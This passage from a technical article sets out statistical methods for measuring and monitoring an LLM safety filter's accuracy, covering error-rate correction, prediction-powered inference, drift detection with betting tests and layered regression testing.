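$$\theta=\frac{p+c-1}{s+c-1}$$

The shop's March file can be used to check the formula. The filter flagged 42 of 200 replies (21%), with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95. The formula gives an unsafe rate of 0.16/0.80, or 20%, which matches the 40 unsafe replies the employees found.

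Suppose a judge flags 12% of a new batch, and an earlier comparison with human labels put its sensitivity at 0.80 and its specificity at 0.95. The corrected rate of unsafe replies is 0.07/0.75, or 9.3%. If the sensitivity has since fallen to 0.60, the correct rate is 0.07/0.55, or 12.7%. A team still using the old sensitivity would report about a quarter too few unsafe replies, and couldn't detect the error from the 12% alone.

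A change in specificity can cause a larger error than a change in sensitivity, because most replies are safe. If sensitivity stays at 0.80 but specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, the correct estimate is 2.9%, and the old calibration gives more than three times that.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges and work out its uncertainty. With $n$ new replies and a calibration set of $m_{\text{safe}}$ safe and $m_{\text{unsafe}}$ unsafe replies, the variance is roughly

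$$\frac{1}{(s+c-1)^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{c(1-c)}{m_{\text{safe}}}+\theta^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{unsafe}}}\right]$$

With 1,000 new replies and a calibration set the same size as the shop's file (160 safe and 40 unsafe), the 9.3% estimate has a 95% margin of error of 5.1 points either way. Most of that margin comes from not knowing the specificity precisely. Running the judge on an unlimited number of new replies would reduce the margin only to 4.4 points.

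If people labelled 200 of the new replies without using the judge, the margin would be smaller, at 4.0 points. Lee and colleagues derive when human labels alone do better. A judge that is right 95% of the time on both safe and unsafe replies improves on human labels alone only if at least 6% of the replies are unsafe. For a judge that is right 99% of the time, the threshold is about 1%. As a rough rule, the judge's error rate has to be lower than the share of unsafe replies, which is hard to achieve for a chatbot that writes one unsafe reply in a thousand. None of the seven judges that Lee and colleagues tried was accurate enough on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbots' answers, though GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is easier.

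### Error rates that don't transfer

The correction sometimes gives an impossible answer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports that its automatic evaluator missed 16.4% of hazardous replies and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. An evaluator with that false-alarm rate should flag at least that share of replies, even if all of them are safe, but the measured unsafe rates were only 11.08% for ordinary prompts and 18.65% for jailbreaks. The corrected rates are therefore negative, at −59% and −42%. Presumably the replies on which people checked the evaluator were harder to judge than the benchmark's replies as a whole.

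A negative rate is easy to notice, but when the error rates are wrong by less, the corrected figure looks reasonable. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) studies the effect of measuring a judge's errors on one model's answers and using them to correct another model's score. The denominator of the formula, $J=s+c-1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Any mismatch in the error rates is divided by $J$, so the same mismatch causes a larger error in the corrected score when the judge is poor.

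In one test, Mistral Large marked two models' answers to biology questions as right or wrong. Its $J$ was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3 12B. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with shared error rates widened the gap to 33 points, still in the wrong direction, with a confidence interval that excluded zero.

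Comparing $J$ for the two models would have given a warning here. But on mathematics questions, the difference in $J$ was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still produced a gap of 8.9 points between models that were almost equal. Fiedler therefore treats a large difference in $J$ as a reason for doubt, but does not assume that models with a small difference can share error rates.

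Fiedler's tests concern correct answers, but the shop would do the same thing if it used the March error rates to correct the October chatbot's figure. Judge errors can also change a ranking of attacks. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest measured success rate ranked lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

### Adding people's labels on a random sample

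Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, propose a different correction that needs no assumptions about the judge's accuracy. A cheap judge gives a verdict on every reply. People, or some better judge, then label a random sample of the same replies. The difference between the two on the sample corrects the cheap judge's overall rate:

$$\hat\theta=\text{flagged share of all replies}+\big(\text{unsafe share of sample}-\text{flagged share of sample}\big)$$

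Suppose an automated judge flags 4.0% of 10,000 replies as unsafe. In a random sample of 500 of them, people find 30 unsafe replies, and the judge flags 22, including 18 of those 30. The judge has therefore missed 12 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 4 safe ones. Its count is 8 too low, which is 1.6% of the sample. Adding this to the 4.0% gives an estimate that 5.6% of the whole batch is unsafe.

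The uncertainty comes mainly from the correction. For 12 of the 500 replies the difference between label and verdict is +1, for 4 it is −1, and for the other 484 it is 0. The variance of these differences is

$$\frac{12+4}{500}-0.016^2=0.0317$$

Dividing by 500 and adding the small variance of the 4.0% gives a standard error of 0.82 points and a 95% margin of 1.6 points. The human labels on the 500 replies alone would give an estimate of 6.0%, with a margin of 2.1 points. Without the judge, people would have to label roughly 800 replies to reach a margin of 1.6 points.

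The table compares the possible estimates from these figures.

| Method | Estimated share of unsafe replies | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap judge on all replies, uncorrected | 4.0% | 0.4 |
| People's labels on the sample alone | 6.0% | 2.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the sample | 5.3% | 2.2 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5.6% | 1.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, tuned | 5.7% | 1.5 |

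The uncorrected rate has by far the smallest margin of error, but that margin covers only the choice of replies, not the judge's errors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples when the labelled replies are chosen at random from the batch.

The tuned version in the last row multiplies the judge's contribution by a weight $\lambda$:

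$$\hat\theta=\text{unsafe share of sample}+\lambda\,\big(\text{flagged share of all replies}-\text{flagged share of sample}\big)$$

With $\lambda=1$ this is the ordinary method, which gives 6.0% + (4.0% − 4.4%) = 5.6%, and with $\lambda=0$ it ignores the judge. The best $\lambda$ here is about 0.75. Tuning $\lambda$ helps little in this example, but it matters with a poor judge, whose verdicts could otherwise make the estimate less precise than using the labels alone.

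All of these methods estimate how often the chatbot writes unsafe replies. The estimate of the judge's miss rate still depends on the 30 unsafe replies in the sample. The judge missed 12 of them, or 40%, with a 95% interval of about 25% to 58%.

A team can improve on a random sample by using the verdicts to choose which outputs people review. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a production system in which people label about 300 generated explanations each week, drawn in fixed proportions from those that the judge approved, sent for revision or dropped. The sample also favours newer catalogue items, where the team expects drift. During a large online trial, the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement every week, but the reviewers found recurring faults that the agreement scores hadn't shown.

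For a safety filter, the team has to read mostly replies the filter passed, because that is where the misses are. It also has to weight the results by how common each group is. If it labelled 250 flagged and 250 passed replies from the batch of 10,000, each flagged reply would represent 1.6 replies and each passed one 38.4. Without those weights, the totals would make the chatbot look far more dangerous than it is.

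### The sample must come from the replies in question

Prediction-powered inference corrects the rate for the batch that supplied the sample. Suppose all 10,000 replies are recordings from March, and the team runs today's judge on them and compares its verdicts with people's labels on 500. The correction removes any error introduced by judge drift, because the same judge gave the verdicts on the batch and the sample. But the resulting 5.6% is the rate for the March chatbot. Even careful labeling of recorded outputs can't correct for target drift, which requires both the batch and the sample to be replies from today's chatbot. If the verdicts are recorded too, the team learns nothing about today's judge either.

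Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to run today's judge on October's replies and correct the result with labels from March. If it does, prediction-powered inference assumes that the average difference between label and verdict hasn't changed since March, while Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't.

If the share of unsafe replies doubles from 6% to 12%, and the judge still catches 60% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 0.85% of safe ones, it will flag 7.9% of all replies. Adding the old correction of 1.6 points gives an estimate of 9.5%, which is too low, whereas Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 12%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason.

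That advantage depends on the judge's error rates staying the same when the chatbot changes, which the experiments with rewritten replies give reason to doubt. If an update changes the chatbot's style as well as how often it misbehaves, neither method can make the old labels usable.

As Fiedler points out, when only the judge has changed, the team can run the new judge on replies that people have already labelled and calculate its error rates without any new human labelling.

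### Checking every week

A team with a regular live sample will want to look at the result each time it comes in. A test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time does so for a single look. If the shop's engineers ran 14 independent tests on an unchanged system, they would have a 51% chance of at least one false alarm:

$$1-0.95^{14}=0.51$$

Ordinary confidence intervals have the same problem. They are valid if the sample size is fixed in advance, but not if the team keeps labelling until the interval looks good. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a chosen probability such as 95%, all contain the true value. The shop could calculate a new interval after every label and stop as soon as it was narrow enough. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of labels.

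For detecting a change, a betting test does the same job. Suppose the March filter missed 15% of the shop's unsafe anchors, and the engineers want to know whether today's filter misses more. They start with an imaginary dollar, draw one of those anchors at random and run the filter on it. If the filter misses it, they double their money. If the filter flags it, they multiply their money by 0.824. With a miss rate of 15% the bet is fair, because

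$$0.15\times2+0.85\times0.824=1$$

As long as nothing has changed, the engineers' money goes up and down, but its average stays at one dollar. Suppose they stop and raise an alarm if they ever reach 20 dollars. If more than one in 20 such games got that far, the average would be above one dollar, which can't happen in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, even if the engineers check after every draw for years.

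If the miss rate has doubled to 30%, the money grows by about 7% per draw and typically reaches 20 dollars after around 42 draws. Statisticians call this kind of running total an e-process. The general rule in *CELEUS* (2026) is to raise the alarm when the total reaches $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### Li's test for whether the system or the judge changed

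An alarm on live replies, such as one from a label-free monitor of a classifier's scores, doesn't show whether the chatbot or the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) runs two betting tests side by side to determine which.

The main test monitors live output. A cheap judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every reply, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30% of them. The test combines the two sets of scores using prediction-powered inference, with the stronger judge's scores in place of human labels. It runs separately for each topic and each criterion, such as helpfulness, and raises an alarm if quality falls.

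The second test uses an anchor set of 200 replies. For every five live replies, the strong judge scores one randomly chosen anchor again. Li takes the gap between the judge's score and the human one, rescales it to a number $g_i$ between 0 and 1, and compares it with the average gap $g_0$ for the original judge. The money after $n$ anchors is

$$W_n=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1+\lambda_i\,(g_i-g_0)\big)$$

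where the stake $\lambda_i$ depends only on earlier results. This version grows if the judge becomes more lenient, and a second one with the sign reversed grows if it becomes stricter. With five criteria there are ten such bets. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 10%, Li raises the alarm only when one of them reaches 100.

The anchors and their labels never change, so a worse chatbot can't affect the second test. Only a change in the judge can. Li's rule compares the times of the two alarms:

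- If neither test raises an alarm, nothing has changed.
- If the anchor alarm comes alone, before the main alarm or at most $W$ live replies after it, the judge has changed.
- If the main alarm comes and the anchors stay quiet for another $W$ replies, the system has changed.

The waiting period $W$ is needed because a stricter judge also lowers the live scores, so the main test may raise its alarm before the anchors provide enough evidence that the judge has changed.

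Li tried the method on two datasets with human ratings, HelpSteer2 (assistants' answers) and TL;DR (summaries of online posts). Li collected the judges' scores once and then simulated streams of 1,200 items from them, with any change starting at item 300. The table shows how 60 simulated streams of each kind ended with $W=300$.

| What really changed | HelpSteer2: judge / system / no alarm | TL;DR: judge / system / no alarm |
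|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 / 0 / 58 | 2 / 0 / 58 |
| System only | 2 / 41 / 17 | 2 / 56 / 2 |
| Judge's version | 60 / 0 / 0 | 50 / 0 / 10 |
| Judge's prompt, made stricter | 57 / 3 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |
| Stricter prompt and worse system | 53 / 7 / 0 | 60 / 0 / 0 |

Li's main results are the 60 of 60 version changes detected on HelpSteer2 and the 110 of 120 runs with the stricter prompt in which the rule correctly identified the judge. On TL;DR the second figure is 120 of 120. (Li's text gives it as 240 of 240, but the detailed results cover only 120 runs.)

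The 60 runs all simulate one version change, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the 120 all simulate one rewritten prompt. These figures show how reliably the method detects those two changes in differently ordered streams, but they don't give a detection rate for version changes in general. Li calls the model change a silent version bump, although it replaces the judge with a smaller model under a different name.

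It was also an easy case for deciding what had changed. The new version was more lenient on average, and the main test detects only falling scores, so the judge's change was very unlikely to set it off. The stricter prompt is the better test because it lowered the live scores, so either alarm could go off first. The rule attributed the drop to the system in 29 of the 120 HelpSteer2 runs with $W=50$, and in 10 with $W=300$. Waiting longer delayed the decision but did not reduce detection.

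The size of the anchor set matters even more. With 50 anchors and one anchor call for every 20 live replies, the method detected the version change in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset. When Li artificially lowered the judge's scores in another test, the main alarm usually came long before the small anchor set showed the change, and the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR.

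Li compares the anchor test with the rolling z-test, which he describes as standard industry practice. Each time a new score arrives, the z-test compares the latest window of anchor scores with the baseline at the 5% level. It raised a false alarm in 75% of unchanged streams on HelpSteer2 and 67% on TL;DR. In the HelpSteer2 streams with a change, 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. The betting test raised false alarms in 3% of unchanged streams. Page–Hinkley, an older method, had its threshold set on separate streams. It kept false alarms to 8% on HelpSteer2 but detected the version change only 8% of the time.

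### What the monitoring costs

Li expresses the cost as a share of what it would cost to run the strong judge on every reply. A call to the cheap judge costs \$0.000195 and a call to the strong one \$0.00156, so the cheap judge costs 0.125 times as much. For $L$ live replies and $S$ calls to the strong judge, the share is

$$0.125+\frac{S}{L}$$

In the main set-up, the strong judge scores 30% of the live replies, plus one anchor for every five live replies, which gives a total cost of 0.125 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.625. Li reports about 0.64. A cheaper set-up costs 0.21 but misses most drops in the system's quality.

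At these prices, judging 10,000 replies with the strong model costs \$15.60, so the main set-up saves less than \$6. The formula leaves out the human labels on the 200 anchors, which would probably cost much more than the amount saved. A small shop therefore has little reason to add a second judge just to save on calls. The anchors are still useful because they can distinguish the two causes of an alarm.

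The method can also be slow when traffic is low. On HelpSteer2, the median alarm came 498 live replies after the version change, and by then the judge had scored about 100 anchors. A service with 50 conversations a day would wait about ten days for that alarm. It could instead run the judge on the whole anchor set at once, much like the 200-call audit that Zhang and Yang propose for a planned change of judge.

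### When the anchors mislead

The anchors show only how the judge scores similar replies. Li pools all topics in the anchor test, so a change in the judge limited to one topic, such as medical questions, would be harder to detect. Like label-free monitors, both tests also fail to detect when the chatbot starts to write unsafe replies that the judge scores like safe ones. The anchor set is fixed, and Li's main test treats the strong judge's scores as correct. *PromptOps* (2026) calls the judge's resulting loss of agreement with people "judge drift", even though the judge itself is unchanged.

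A safety team should also be wary of averages, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a new version of the shop's filter misses four more of the unsafe anchors and wrongly flags four more of the safe ones. The misses lower the average gap and the wrong flags raise it by the same amount, so Li's test would not detect a change. The team could avoid this by running one bet on the unsafe anchors and another on the safe ones, with the threshold doubled to keep the test's overall chance of a false alarm the same.

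Wrong human labels harm the anchor test much less than they harm the Rogan–Gladen correction and prediction-powered inference, which both treat the labels as the truth. If an employee marked a harmless reply as unsafe, the error is already part of the anchor test's baseline gap and stays the same from then on. A change of policy makes the labels out of date for all three methods. If the shop updates the filter's prompt to match the new policy, the anchor test will flag the filter as changed, even though it is now right. Li recommends relabelling the anchors from time to time.

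When the system and the judge change together, Li's rule is designed to name only the judge. In 53 of the 110 HelpSteer2 runs that count as correct, the system had also become worse, but the verdict didn't show it. Li reasons that nobody should trust the live scores until the team has checked the new judge against people's labels. Until then, an engineer who takes a verdict of "judge" to mean that the chatbot is fine could leave a fault in place. People's labels on a random sample of current replies would expose the fault, because they don't depend on either version of the judge.

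## Designing a test suite with recorded and live parts

The shop would learn the most about its system by labeling current replies, but nobody can read new replies every time a programmer edits the parser. The engineers can instead match each kind of change to the test that takes the least work and would still expose a fault in it. The table describes a five-layer suite for the chat filter. It assumes that the chatbot writes 3,000 replies a month and that the shop has expanded its file to 200 unsafe and 200 safe replies, all labeled by people.

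| Layer | When it runs | Rough cost | Faults it can catch | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Every code change | No model calls, a few seconds | Bugs in parsing, blocking and logging | The code still handles the filter's saved answers correctly |
| Re-scoring | Any change to the filter, its prompt or its threshold | 1,200 calls, about \$2 | A worse filter, a bad prompt, a misplaced threshold | Today's filter handles the saved replies about as well as the old one did |
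| Daily live check | Every night | 100 calls, about 16 cents | Retired models, new response formats, large unannounced changes | The live services worked last night, and the filter hadn't changed drastically |
| Regeneration | Before the shop adopts a new chatbot model | 8,000 calls, about \$12, and a day of reading | New misbehaviour, or a new style that the filter misses | On the chosen prompts, the new model did no worse than the old one, within a stated margin |
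| Sampled live traffic | Every week after release | 100 replies to read, under two hours | New customer behaviour, faults that exist only in the live product | The share of unsafe replies reaching customers was below a stated limit |

The dollar figures use the \$0.00156 per call that Li paid for a strong judge. The cost would be lower with a small classifier and higher for long conversations. The reading times are based on one minute per reply.

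### How many unsafe replies the file needs

The original file had 40 unsafe replies, which is too few to detect a moderate decline. Suppose a filter's recall (its sensitivity, or 1 minus the miss rate) is 95%, and a team wants to notice a fall to 90%. The number of unsafe replies it needs is

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.95\times0.05}+0.84\sqrt{0.90\times0.10}}{0.95-0.90}\right)^2\approx185$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect four out of five such falls. By the same formula, a test with 40 unsafe replies would reliably detect only a fall from the March filter's 85% to about 68% or lower.

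The calculation treats the old filter's 95% recall as known. If the team has to estimate that recall from a separate set of replies, it needs about 435 unsafe replies in each set. Running both filters on the same replies greatly reduces the number needed.

If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, the shop would need about 185,000 live replies to get 185 unsafe ones. That would take five years, and the supplier would probably have replaced both models by then. People would also have to read all 185,000, because searching with the filter would leave out the unsafe replies it misses. A business of this size therefore can't measure its filter's recall on live traffic and has to keep recorded unsafe examples. It can collect them from old logs, employees who attack the chatbot on purpose, and public datasets.

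The 185 replies should come from different prompts. Five replies to each of 40 prompts make 200, but if replies to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, they carry only as much information as

$$\frac{200}{1+(5-1)\times0.5}\approx67$$

independent replies.

### Replay and missing recordings

Besides ordinary verdicts, the replay tests should include bad answers, such as an empty response, half a word or a refusal to judge. For each one, the engineers decide in advance what the application should do. If the classifier is a safety filter, the application should presumably block the reply. lmms-eval's *Response Cache*, part of the documentation for a multimodal model testing toolkit, describes a cache that doesn't save empty or malformed responses. That rule suits a file of verdicts, because an empty response isn't a verdict, but the engineers should keep the bad answers in a separate file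 for testing the parser.

A request with no recording should make the build fail. If the test tool called the live model instead and saved the result, the recording file would gradually mix verdicts from different dates. If it skipped the case, the build log might show "387 of 387 passed", with no sign that 13 of the 400 cases were skipped. When the build fails, somebody has to find out why the request changed. If the cause is an edited policy or filter prompt, re-scoring is also needed.

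### Re-scoring and the flip rate

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) evaluation framework, can collect outputs and score them in separate steps. UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow* explains how to save a model's outputs without scores and later run several judges on the same file. By default, Inspect adds new scores alongside the old ones, so the two can be compared.

According to UK AISI's *inspect score*, the command for scoring a saved run uses the models recorded in the log unless the engineer overrides them. If a log from March names the March filter as the grader, an engineer who re-scores it in October without overriding that setting will test the March filter instead of the current one.

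With both sets of verdicts in hand, the engineers can calculate the flip rate between versions, which is the share of inputs on which the old and new versions reach different outcomes. (Ayyagari's flip rate compared reruns of one judge.) Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define it as

$$D=\Pr_x\big[g_{\text{old}}(x)\neq g_{\text{new}}(x)\big]$$

where $g(x)$ is the outcome for input $x$, such as "block" or "allow". They recommend testing each update on a permanent regression set and on a fresh set that differs from it. A flip isn't necessarily a fault, since the new version may have corrected an old mistake, but it shows the engineers which inputs to inspect.

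Say a new filter changes 20 of the shop's 400 verdicts, a flip rate of 5%, while a rerun of the old filter changes 4. Of the 20 flips, 12 are unsafe replies that the new filter now misses, 3 are unsafe replies that it now catches, and 5 are safe replies. The new filter therefore misses 9 more of the 200 unsafe replies, so recall has fallen by 4.5 percentage points. If flips in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. The shop has good reason to keep the old filter for now, or to look for something that the 12 new misses have in common.

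The flip rate can also save a lot of labelling on new replies. If both filters read 10,000 live replies and disagree on 150, people need to label only those 150 to find out which filter catches more unsafe replies, because both filters catch the same ones among the other 9,850. The 150 labels don't give either filter's miss rate, since both may have missed some of the same unsafe replies.

A flip rate is less informative about the chatbot itself. Abbas and colleagues point out that it can't detect a change in an answer's content if the type of outcome stays the same. For example, two versions of the chatbot might both answer a question about cleaning products, one with safe advice and the other with dangerous advice.

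Engineers who rewrite the filter's prompt until it does well on the file may have fitted it to those 400 replies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends tuning on 70% to 80% of the items and reporting results on the rest. If the reporting set is a quarter of the file and must contain 185 unsafe replies, the shop would need 740 unsafe replies in all. The guidance adds that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that absolute numbers matter more. The shop would do better to tune on a few dozen extra examples and keep the main file for testing.

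### The daily live check

Each night, the shop sends 30 fixed prompts through the live chatbot and filter, which takes 60 calls. It also runs the filter on 40 saved replies drawn at random from the file. The chatbot's wording will vary, so the test shouldn't compare its replies with yesterday's. It can check that either the chatbot refuses a few plainly forbidden requests or the filter blocks the answers, and that ordinary questions get through. The 40 saved replies serve as an anchor set, and a betting test can combine the results from many nights.

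The live responses also show whether the replayed recordings still have the right format. MockServer's *Class DriftDetector* documents a tool that sends each recorded request to the live provider and compares the structure of the new response with that of the saved one. The tool reports new or missing fields and values that have changed type, such as from a number to text.

The tool ignores the values in a response. If the filter's saved response contains the verdict "unsafe" and a score of 0.93, the tool reports drift when the provider renames the score field, but not when the filter reverses its decision and returns "safe" and 0.07 in the same fields. MockServer's developers chose this so that harmless changes of wording wouldn't set off alarms. But the verdict is the most important part of a safety filter's response, and the shop can compare verdicts at no extra cost because it has already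 paid for the live call.

MockServer labels a request COULD_NOT_CHECK if the network fails or the provider returns an error. If the supplier had retired the filter, every request might get that label and the report would show no drift. The shop should therefore treat an unchecked recording as a problem to investigate, although a single network error shouldn't trigger an urgent alert.

### Regeneration before a new chatbot model

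Before the shop changes the chatbot's model, it gives saved conversations to the candidate model and runs the current filter on the replies. It uses two sets. The first is 1,000 recent conversations chosen at random, because OpenAI's simulations did better with recent conversations than with old ones. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe, that set would produce only about one unsafe reply, so the second set consists of the 200 prompts that led to the unsafe replies in the file. The engineers collect five replies to each of these prompts.

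The engineers shouldn't compare the candidate's results on the second set with the file, which contains 200 unsafe replies to those 200 prompts only because they selected it that way. If each prompt leads the old chatbot to write an unsafe reply 30% of the time, running the unchanged chatbot once more on every prompt would produce about 60 unsafe replies. A candidate that also wrote 60 would appear to have removed 70% of the problem without being any safer. The engineers need to run both models on the same day, which they can do only while the old one is still available. This produces 4,000 new replies and 4,000 filter verdicts, and people then read about 400 of the replies.

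Collecting several replies per prompt is useful because a single reply can miss a fault. If a model replies unsafely to a prompt 30% of the time, one try has a 30% chance of producing an unsafe reply, while five tries have an 83% chance of producing at least one. Repeats also show whether unsafe replies are concentrated in a few prompts or occur occasionally across many. The Inspect framework caches each round of replies separately so that each repeat is a new reply. If an engineer turns that setting off, the five replies may be copies of one.

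The requests should go through the same code, settings and services as customers' messages, since a test environment that differed from the live one caused most of OpenAI's largest forecasting errors. Airbnb also sends a small set of inputs through its whole production path for every release candidate, as Saberidokht describes in *From weeks to a day*. The set follows real traffic but includes extra cases from less common regions, unusual types of input and past incidents. It is meant to catch faults between components that work well separately, such as preprocessing that cuts off a field the model needs. Saberidokht doesn't report how many faults it has caught.

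### Live traffic after release

The filter checks about 700 replies a week and, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, flags roughly 35 of them. Employees read all the flagged replies and a random sample of 65 that the filter passed. They then weight each group by its share of the week's replies, and can use the judge's verdicts on the unread replies to narrow the margin of error.

After 13 weeks, they will have read 845 passed replies. If none was unsafe, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe share of passed replies is about 0.35%. If one reply in 1,000 is unsafe and the filter misses 15% of those, the true share is only about 0.015%. If the filter missed every unsafe reply, the share would still be only about 0.1%, and a sample of 845 would contain none about 43% of the time. Finding no unsafe replies in 13 weeks therefore can't show that the filter still works, but it can rule out a large rise in the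 unsafe replies that get through, for example to 1% of passed replies. The shop still needs this layer because it is the only one where real customers can ask questions the engineers didn't think of.

### What to save with each recording

A saved reply or verdict has little use unless testers know which system produced it. The International Network's guidance recommends keeping complete logs of both the tested model and the judge, along with the model version, provider, settings and an identifier for the code version. For a safety filter, testers should also save the policy and the reason for choosing each reply.

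| What to save | Why the shop needs it |
|---|---|
| The full request, including hidden instructions and retrieved documents | Otherwise, re-scoring gives the filter a different input |
| The raw response, before the parser reads it | Replay can't test the parser on an answer that it has already parsed |
| The model name requested, the version the server reported, and the provider | An undated name can refer to different models over time |
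| Date, time and the provider's request identifier | Engineers can check for an incident that day and ask the provider about it |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and other settings, and the number of the repeat | A different setting can look like drift |
| The judge's prompt, score and threshold | A label alone can't show the effect of a new threshold |
| The policy version and the human label | A label may be wrong under a newer policy |
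| How the reply got into the file | Replies that the filter flagged can't be used to measure its miss rate |

Evaluation tools store much, but not all, of this automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect records the model, date, settings and scores, and usually the provider's request identifiers. By default, it saves the raw request and response only for errors and the first few calls to each model, so an engineer who wants material for replay has to turn on full logging. If somebody corrects a score by hand, Inspect can keep the old value with the editor's name and reason.

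How long a recording stays valid depends on what the shop uses it for. The shop can re-score a saved reply indefinitely, although the reply becomes weaker evidence of what the chatbot writes now. A human label expires when the policy changes. A frozen verdict can test the parser as long as the live response keeps the same format, so the shop should replace it when the format check detects a change. Discarding it every week would only make builds need API keys again.

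The limit should be much shorter if the shop treats a saved verdict as evidence of how the filter behaves today. The verdict expires as soon as the filter's model, prompt or settings change. The filter could also change without notice, so the verdict needs an expiry date too. UK AISI's *Caching* gives one week as Inspect's default for saved model responses. If the filter's endpoint changes at the average rate Chauvin and colleagues observed, 0.86 times a year, the chance of at least one change is 1.6% in a week, 7% in 30 days and 19% in 90 days. A week therefore looks cautious, and a month would be defensible for a low-risk application.

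Inspect reuses a saved response only if the model's name and the rest of the request match, so AISI recommends dated model names, which change with each version.

### Objections to live judging

A tolerance band addresses developers' objection that a live judge makes builds fail at random. If 1% of the filter's verdicts change on a rerun and the test passes only if all 400 verdicts stay the same, it will fail on 98% of runs without any real change. On average, 4 verdicts will change per run. If the test allows up to 9, it will fail by chance in a little under 1% of runs, or about three times a year if it runs nightly.

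Small declines can also fall within the band. If a new version reliably missed five more of the 200 unsafe replies, the test would still pass about 63% of the time. The shop can lower that figure by adding more unsafe examples, or by setting a narrower limit for them and a wider one for safe replies.

Repeated runs reduce the noise too, but a majority vote is a poor way to combine their verdicts in a safety test. If the filter misses a certain unsafe reply on 10% of runs, the majority of three runs would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. In live use the filter reads each reply once, so customers face the 10% miss rate. The engineers should average the miss rate over the runs and keep a list of the replies on which the verdict varies. Saberidokht also objects to majority voting because it finds a judge's most typical verdict, which may not be the correct one.

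The shop can also let the daily check raise an alarm without blocking a release, though a fault may then reach customers before anybody reads the alarm. With 100 replies a day and one unsafe reply in 1,000, a day's delay lets through about 0.1 unsafe replies on average, even if the filter has stopped working completely. A service that writes a million replies a day would let through 1,000 unsafe replies, so it should be able to switch to a backup filter automatically. For both the shop and the larger service, re-scoring and regeneration should block a release, because they run when the team has chosen to change something and can wait a few hours.

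Cost is a weaker objection. At Li's price, the 20,000 live calls a day in the opening example would cost about \$11,400 a year. The layered suite would cost about \$100 a year in calls, assuming monthly re-scoring and two new chatbot models. It would also take about 100 hours of reading replies. The shop could save more money by reading fewer replies than by cutting live calls, but doing so would remove its only independent check on the filter.

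The last objection is that a live judge adds noise to comparisons. Saberidokht reports that the same judge's results at Airbnb vary by about 1% between runs on the same data, while engineers are often looking for improvements of 1% to 3%. More than half of the outputs from different candidate models were identical. Airbnb therefore saves each judge score and reuses it whenever the sample, output, judge configuration and metric are the same.

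Caching verdicts removes differences that come only from judging identical text twice. If half the outputs match, the judge's noise in the comparison falls by about 29%. But the cache also keeps any verdict the judge got wrong by chance. If the shop judged one candidate in March and another in October, identical replies would keep their March verdicts while new ones got October verdicts, mixing results from two versions of the judge. The shop can avoid this mixing by starting a new cache for each comparison and judging all the candidates on the same day.

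### Published guidance

The framework that Chishti and colleagues published in April 2026 is the closest to this suite, although it concerns model updates in general. A team writes "production contracts", which are measurable rules for what the application needs. It groups its test prompts by risk and sets a "compatibility gate", which stops an update for review if any group breaks its rule. In their example of a coding assistant, more than 95% of database tasks must pass, all JSON output must be valid, and no code may violate security rules. Separate groups prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. The shop might set one rule for rude replies and a stricter one for replies about self-harm.

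The researchers tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models with 25 prompts. Responses to tasks that required JSON varied more between models than database or login code did. Opus 4.5, for example, wrapped its output in extra metadata, which could break a parser. The researchers call the trial exploratory and say they chose their thresholds by intuition. They leave open how many runs are enough and how to be sure the prompts cover the important risks.

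The number of prompts matters when a test requires zero violations. The 25 prompts covered three areas, or about eight each. If all eight prompts in an area passed, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate for similar prompts would still be 31%. Running the same eight prompts more times would do little to lower that limit.

Abbas and colleagues argue that a team should treat severe harms as limits that no gain elsewhere can offset. Their paper reports no experiments, and they call the choice of limits a value judgement. They want someone other than the operator to have a say in that choice, because looser limits make more systems look acceptable.

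Official guidance is more general. NIST announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and voluntary, and intends them for developers, companies that deploy AI systems and outside evaluators.

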